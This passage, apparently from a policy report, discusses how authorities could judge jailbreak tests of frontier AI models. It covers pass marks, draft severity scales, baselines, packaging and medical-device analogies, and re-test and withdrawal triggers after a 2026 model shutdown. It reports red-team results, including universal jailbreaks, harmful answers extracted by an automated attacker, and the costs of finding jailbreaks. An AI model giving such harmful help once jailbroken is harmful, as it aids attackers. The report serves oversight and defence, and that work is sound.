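An authority that had to choose should probably prefer the developer's own red team, working under protected conditions with surprise re-checks, to a laboratory that the developer picks, pays and can replace. The team would know the system better, and someone would be checking its work. The American rules for toy laboratories already allow this kind of arrangement. Boeing's experience suggests the protection would have to cover salaries and promotions as well as dismissal.

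## What result is good enough, and for how long?

Even a tester everyone trusts can only provide a measurement. An authority must still decide what result counts as a pass and how long a pass stays valid. When the US government stopped Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, there was no agreed pass mark, and officials and Anthropic seem to have had very different ones in mind.

### Five pass marks applied to Fable 5

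The strictest mark allows no jailbreak at all. US officials wanted this, as WIRED reported in June 2026. Fable 5 could not have met it. Franco's attacking program got 702 confirmed harmful answers from the model, within one or two revisions of a prompt and without a human expert. It got 1,620 from Claude Opus 4.8, which the government left on sale, so an authority that applied this mark evenly would have had to withdraw the older model too. In the same month Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

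A ban on jailbreaks also requires agreement on what a jailbreak is. Katie Moussouris told The Atlantic that Amazon's finding was just "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Anthropic has used two standards of its own. One is that nobody has found a universal jailbreak. The other is that safeguards withstand several days of expert attack, as Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to do. UK AISI's testers needed no more than six hours in April 2026 to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. GPT-5.5 would therefore have failed both standards, at least until OpenAI fixed the problem.

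A fourth mark permits a release if the model gives attackers no more help than the models they can already use. Safeguards still need testing, because a model capable of giving more help meets this mark only while its safeguards hold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked because it could give a malicious user abilities available nowhere else.

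The least demanding standard is the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which covers only attacks that are already public. It comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit that also tests models for developers. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), testers ran 1,500 combinations of known techniques against each of four models. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,200.

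If $14,200 is what the failed search cost, the reasoning behind the 3/n bound lets us be 95% confident only that the average cost exceeds about $4,700, which many criminal groups could afford. The standard is also only a minimum. An AI Frontiers article co-written by FAR.AI's chief executive mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

| Pass mark | Fable 5 at launch, 9 June | After Amazon's report, 12 June |
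|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | Fail | Fail |
| No universal jailbreak found | Pass, with UK AISI still attacking | Pass |
| Several days of expert attack | Fail if answers to single questions count; pass if only a complete long task counts | The same |
| No more uplift than available models | Pass, if the classifiers hold | Pass, by Anthropic's comparison |
| Withstands public attacks | Probably a pass; FAR.AI tested it only in July | Probably a pass |

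Only the first mark clearly supports the shutdown, and the government did not apply it to anyone else. The uplift mark is closest to what an authority should care about because it concerns what an attacker gains, but using it requires someone to measure that gain.

### The draft severity scale

In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the severity scale that it was developing with other companies. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, rates individual jailbreaks rather than models, and covers only computer security. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

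| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level work, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of target |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second try |
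| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

The first and third axes concern different skills, hacking and using language models. A jailbreak has a low capability gain if it helps only novice hackers, and it is hard to weaponise if only a very experienced user of language models can reproduce it.

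The assessor adds up the scores to get a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many attack tasks gets a 4. A harmless demonstration of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, gets a 0.

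Two rules modify the sum. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is level 0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the assessor may raise the computed level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or a weakness that will take a long time to fix. The second rule stops a developer from calculating a high level and then justifying a lower one, but the developer can still choose low scores before the level is calculated.

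Under the rule about zero gain, a jailbreak's severity rating can depend heavily on when it is assessed. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the jailbreak counts as severe in December 2021 and as level 0 today, although the model's behaviour is essentially the same.

If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's jailbreak would also be level 0, however easily Amazon's researchers found it.

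### Who sets the baseline

Measuring capability gain requires a baseline. Before the Fable 5 case, the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, called the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have, including scanners and other publicly deployed resources. It doesn't say who decides which tools count, and in practice the developer whose model failed chooses the comparison.

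Tests of the later Claude Fable 5.1 show how much can depend on that choice. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the model. In four sessions it obtained a working exploit by combining pieces written by Fable 5.1 with a less capable model's work. Anthropic wrote that it expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided, which is plausible because the weaker model supplied the critical steps. But the system card reports no attempt to build the exploit without Fable 5.1, which would have been the obvious way to measure how much Fable 5.1 contributed.

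The baseline also depends on other companies' safeguards. If a strong model costs $58 to jailbreak, attackers can already use its abilities, so a jailbreak that exposes the same abilities in a better protected model adds little danger. This assessment is fair, but it also means that one careless developer makes jailbreaks of other developers' models count as less severe, which weakens the incentive to protect a model well.

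A standard that compares a new model with an existing one becomes looser if the baseline is replaced by a more capable model. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 wrote a working Firefox exploit in 8.8% of trials, and its successor Opus 5 did so in 52.4%. Changing the standard from "no more help than Opus 4.8" to "no more help than an unprotected Opus 5" would therefore permit a success rate about six times as high. Anthropic has not made this change for hacking, where requests that Fable 5.1's classifiers block still go to Opus 4.8. For biology, Fable 5's blocked requests were going to Opus 5 by August 2026.

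Anthropic has also changed which behaviour it permits. In June, Amazon's researchers mostly got a list of software vulnerabilities from Fable 5. Anthropic then allowed Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, and it lets Fable 5.1 do so for any customer. Both decisions are defensible, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't, and Fable 5.1 still blocks the same search in compiled programs. But behaviour that helped bring about an export-control order became a normal product feature within months. An authority that wants to notice such changes should record the baseline and its date beside every severity level.

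### Rival scales, revisions and criticism

CNAS proposed a different scale four days before Anthropic outlined its own. It would rate a jailbreak by:

- universality, meaning the range of requests it works on;
- depth, from single answers to long tasks that the model carries out by itself;
- unlocks, meaning how dangerous the exposed content is;
- diffusion, meaning how many people can get or reproduce the jailbreak.

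The main difference is that CAISI and the NSA would do the rating under the CNAS proposal. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and choose a response based on the results, ranging from a patch to cutting off public access. That would have helped in June, when the public had only Anthropic's comparison. The depth axis would also have recorded the difference between UK AISI's quick success with single questions and its partial success on longer tasks.

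In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework that uses similar axes. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, assessors give each axis 0 to 3 points and combine them into a rating from low to critical. The top score for capability gain means the jailbroken model attacks about as well as one with no safeguards. The top score for scope requires a jailbreak to work in at least two unrelated categories of attack without a redesign. A developer's ordinary policies should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero. The baseline still moves as models improve, so a jailbreak that scores zero in 2028 might have scored higher in 2026.

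The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. The clearest use of such a scale in a release so far is Anthropic's statement that it has found no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That statement could be true even if UK AISI had a working universal jailbreak, because a technique that a trusted finder keeps secret gets no points for discoverability.

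Critics of Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale come mostly from software security, which has rated flaws on a ten-point scale called CVSS for about two decades. A Resilient Cyber article points out that a US government directive recently stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, because they ignore whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected system does. Anthropic's draft has the same gap, so a jailbroken customer-service chatbot can get the same level as a jailbroken agent that runs a company's servers. The article also objects that the rated companies own the scale, and proposes moving it to a body such as OWASP, a software security organisation. This objection is sound, although the article's author helped to found OWASP's competing scale.

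AI Frontiers supports the draft but wants an independent expert to hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the number of such cases would become public. Techzine raises the concern that Anthropic is writing rules that will lock in the large American companies, and questions whether Chinese developers would follow them. It also notes that OpenAI was missing from the first group of partners. The Forum's version largely answers this last point, since Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI among the Forum's members.

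### Packaging that some children can open

American law on child-resistant packaging sets a numerical pass mark that a package can meet even if some children open it. The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 requires packaging that is significantly difficult for children under five to open, but explicitly does not require it to keep out every child.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission's test for child-resistant packaging uses up to 200 children aged 42 to 51 months. They have five minutes to open the package. A tester then shows those who failed how to open it, tells them they may use their teeth, and gives them five more minutes. At least 85% of the children must fail to open an ordinary package in the first five minutes, and at least 80% must fail over the whole test. A package can therefore pass even if 40 of 200 children open it.

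Child-resistant packaging saves lives even though it is imperfect. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Commission, estimated in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1996 that it had prevented about 460 deaths of young children from prescription medicines between 1974 and 1992, a reduction of up to 45%.

In child-resistant packaging tests of tablets in individual blisters, a child counts as a failure only after reaching more than eight tablets or an amount that could seriously harm a 25-pound child, whichever is lower. A jailbreak standard could usefully state how much help counts as a break, which would settle whether UK AISI's single answers meant that Fable 5 had failed.

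At least 90% of a panel of adults aged 50 to 70 must also be able to open the packaging and, if it is resealable, close it properly. A jailbreak test needs a similar limit on false alarms. Otherwise a developer could pass by blocking everything, as Anthropic nearly did with biology when it launched Fable 5.

The 80% pass mark for child-resistant bottles would be a poor one for dangerous AI models. One person can publish a jailbreak for everyone to use, whereas a child who opens a bottle doesn't make the next one easier for other children to open. A dangerous model could also harm more people than the few hurt in the worst bottle accident. A percentage is reasonable for narrow jailbreaks that can do only limited harm, but a single confirmed universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with a pathogen should count as a failed test.

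### Medical devices that resemble older ones

The uplift mark resembles the standard the FDA uses to clear most medical devices of moderate risk. The maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, rather than proving its safety from scratch. The new device must have the same intended use as the old one. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.

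Comparing a new medical device with an older one saves a lot of repeated testing, but the comparison is only as good as the older device. The system Congress created in 1976 let makers compare new devices with ones already on the market, most of which nobody had systematically reviewed. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine concluded that clearance by this route did not establish that a device was safe and effective, and recommended replacing the system. The committee did not think unsafe devices were causing a public health crisis, and the FDA kept the system.

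Small differences can also add up over generations. The ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy, reached American patients through this route without a clinical trial. In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy had recalled the implant in 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years.

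The same could happen with jailbreak results. Suppose a test can't reliably detect a rise of one percentage point in the attack success rate, and each model only has to match its predecessor. The rate could then rise from 5% to 15% over ten generations without any model failing the comparison. The EU's Code of Practice creates a similar risk by letting a developer skip outside evaluators for a model about as safe as an earlier one.

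The remedy is to compare each model with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. Anthropic did part of this when it revised its automated attack test for Fable 5.1. It removed two tasks, added seven and also ran the new version on three older models. An authority could require the developer to keep one old model, with its original safeguards, as a permanent reference.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

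A jailbreak result describes one model with one set of safeguards, under the attacks the testers knew at the time. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 safeguards report that the effectiveness of safeguards "may shift dynamically", and promised to keep checking whether they were sufficient.

Fable 5's safeguards changed at least twice in its first two months. Anthropic added a classifier against Amazon's technique before the relaunch. In August it retrained its biology classifier under rewritten rules, which reduced biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use research. The announcement includes no attack success rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier also became easier to bypass.

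New attacks can make a result obsolete even if the product stays the same. In January 2026, according to CNAS, Anthropic's latest defences had survived 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak. In February, UK AISI developed a much stronger automated attack method. The January result was still true, but it was weak evidence of how well the defences would resist attackers who had the new method.

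### Changes agreed in advance, and recalls

The FDA has the same problem with medical devices that use AI, because their makers want to retrain them after approval. Since December 2022, American law has allowed a maker to agree on changes with the agency beforehand. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes and their risks, how it will retrain and test each new version, and what performance that version must reach. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

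A plan for a jailbreak classifier could let the developer retrain it at any time, as long as all recorded attacks still fail and an adaptive attacker succeeds no more often than before. Anthropic could have made its August update immediately under such a plan, with a test result to support it.

The FDA also has a procedure for withdrawing devices. Makers start most recalls themselves, and must report within ten working days any repair or removal they carried out to reduce a health risk. If there is a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death, the agency can order the maker to stop distributing it. The maker can then have a hearing within ten days, after which the agency decides whether to order a recall. By contrast, Anthropic says it had 90 minutes and no details of the threat.

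AI developers have parts of such a system. Since the shutdown, Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing. It also opened a channel for reporting computer security jailbreaks. AI Frontiers considers the channel unusually open because anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI offer bounties for those jailbreaks under strict secrecy rules.

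Other developers do less. According to AI Frontiers, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article, sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A rule that reopens an approval when somebody finds a serious jailbreak won't work if nobody reads the report.

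### Possible triggers for re-testing and withdrawal

The triggers below are inferred from these practices. No authority or developer has adopted them as a set, and the deadlines are estimates.

| Event | Re-test | Restriction or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changes a classifier or the model that answers blocked requests | Re-run all recorded attacks before the change; add new adaptive attacks if more requests will get through | Keep the old version if the new one does worse |
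| Somebody discloses a new general method of attack | Within ten working days | Restrict the model if the method gives a universal jailbreak with real uplift |
| A tester confirms a jailbreak of high or critical severity | Immediately, including variants and other companies' models | Restrict at once if the technique is public, otherwise after ten days without a fix |
| The model turns out to be more capable than the release tests showed | Repeat the whole assessment | Restrict the new ability until the assessment is complete |
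| Six months pass | Run a full test with current attacks | The approval lapses if the developer submits no new result |

Ten working days should be enough to try a new method, since Trajectory Labs took five days to adapt an older attack to Fable 5's final safeguards. Ten days is also the upper end of what Anthropic expected for many fixes. The six-month limit is more arbitrary. An authority could shorten it for developers whose models have more serious jailbreaks than the developers forecast, much as bank supervisors penalise banks whose models make wrong forecasts too often.

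A developer should normally restrict a model before withdrawing it. It can send every request in one domain to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with almost all biology requests at launch, and leave the rest of the product running. This still depends on a classifier to recognise the domain, and an attacker may be able to disguise a request. But it is easier to detect biology in general than to separate dangerous biology from harmless biology. If attackers get past the broad block as well, the developer should withdraw the model.

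Under these triggers, Amazon's report would have led to an immediate check of its severity, including the comparison with other models that Anthropic published 18 days later. If the government's own testers had confirmed that comparison, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale while Anthropic fixed the classifier. The consequences would have been more serious if UK AISI had extended its unfinished attack to complete long tasks. Anthropic would then have had to stop the attack within ten days or send all computer security requests to Opus 4.8.
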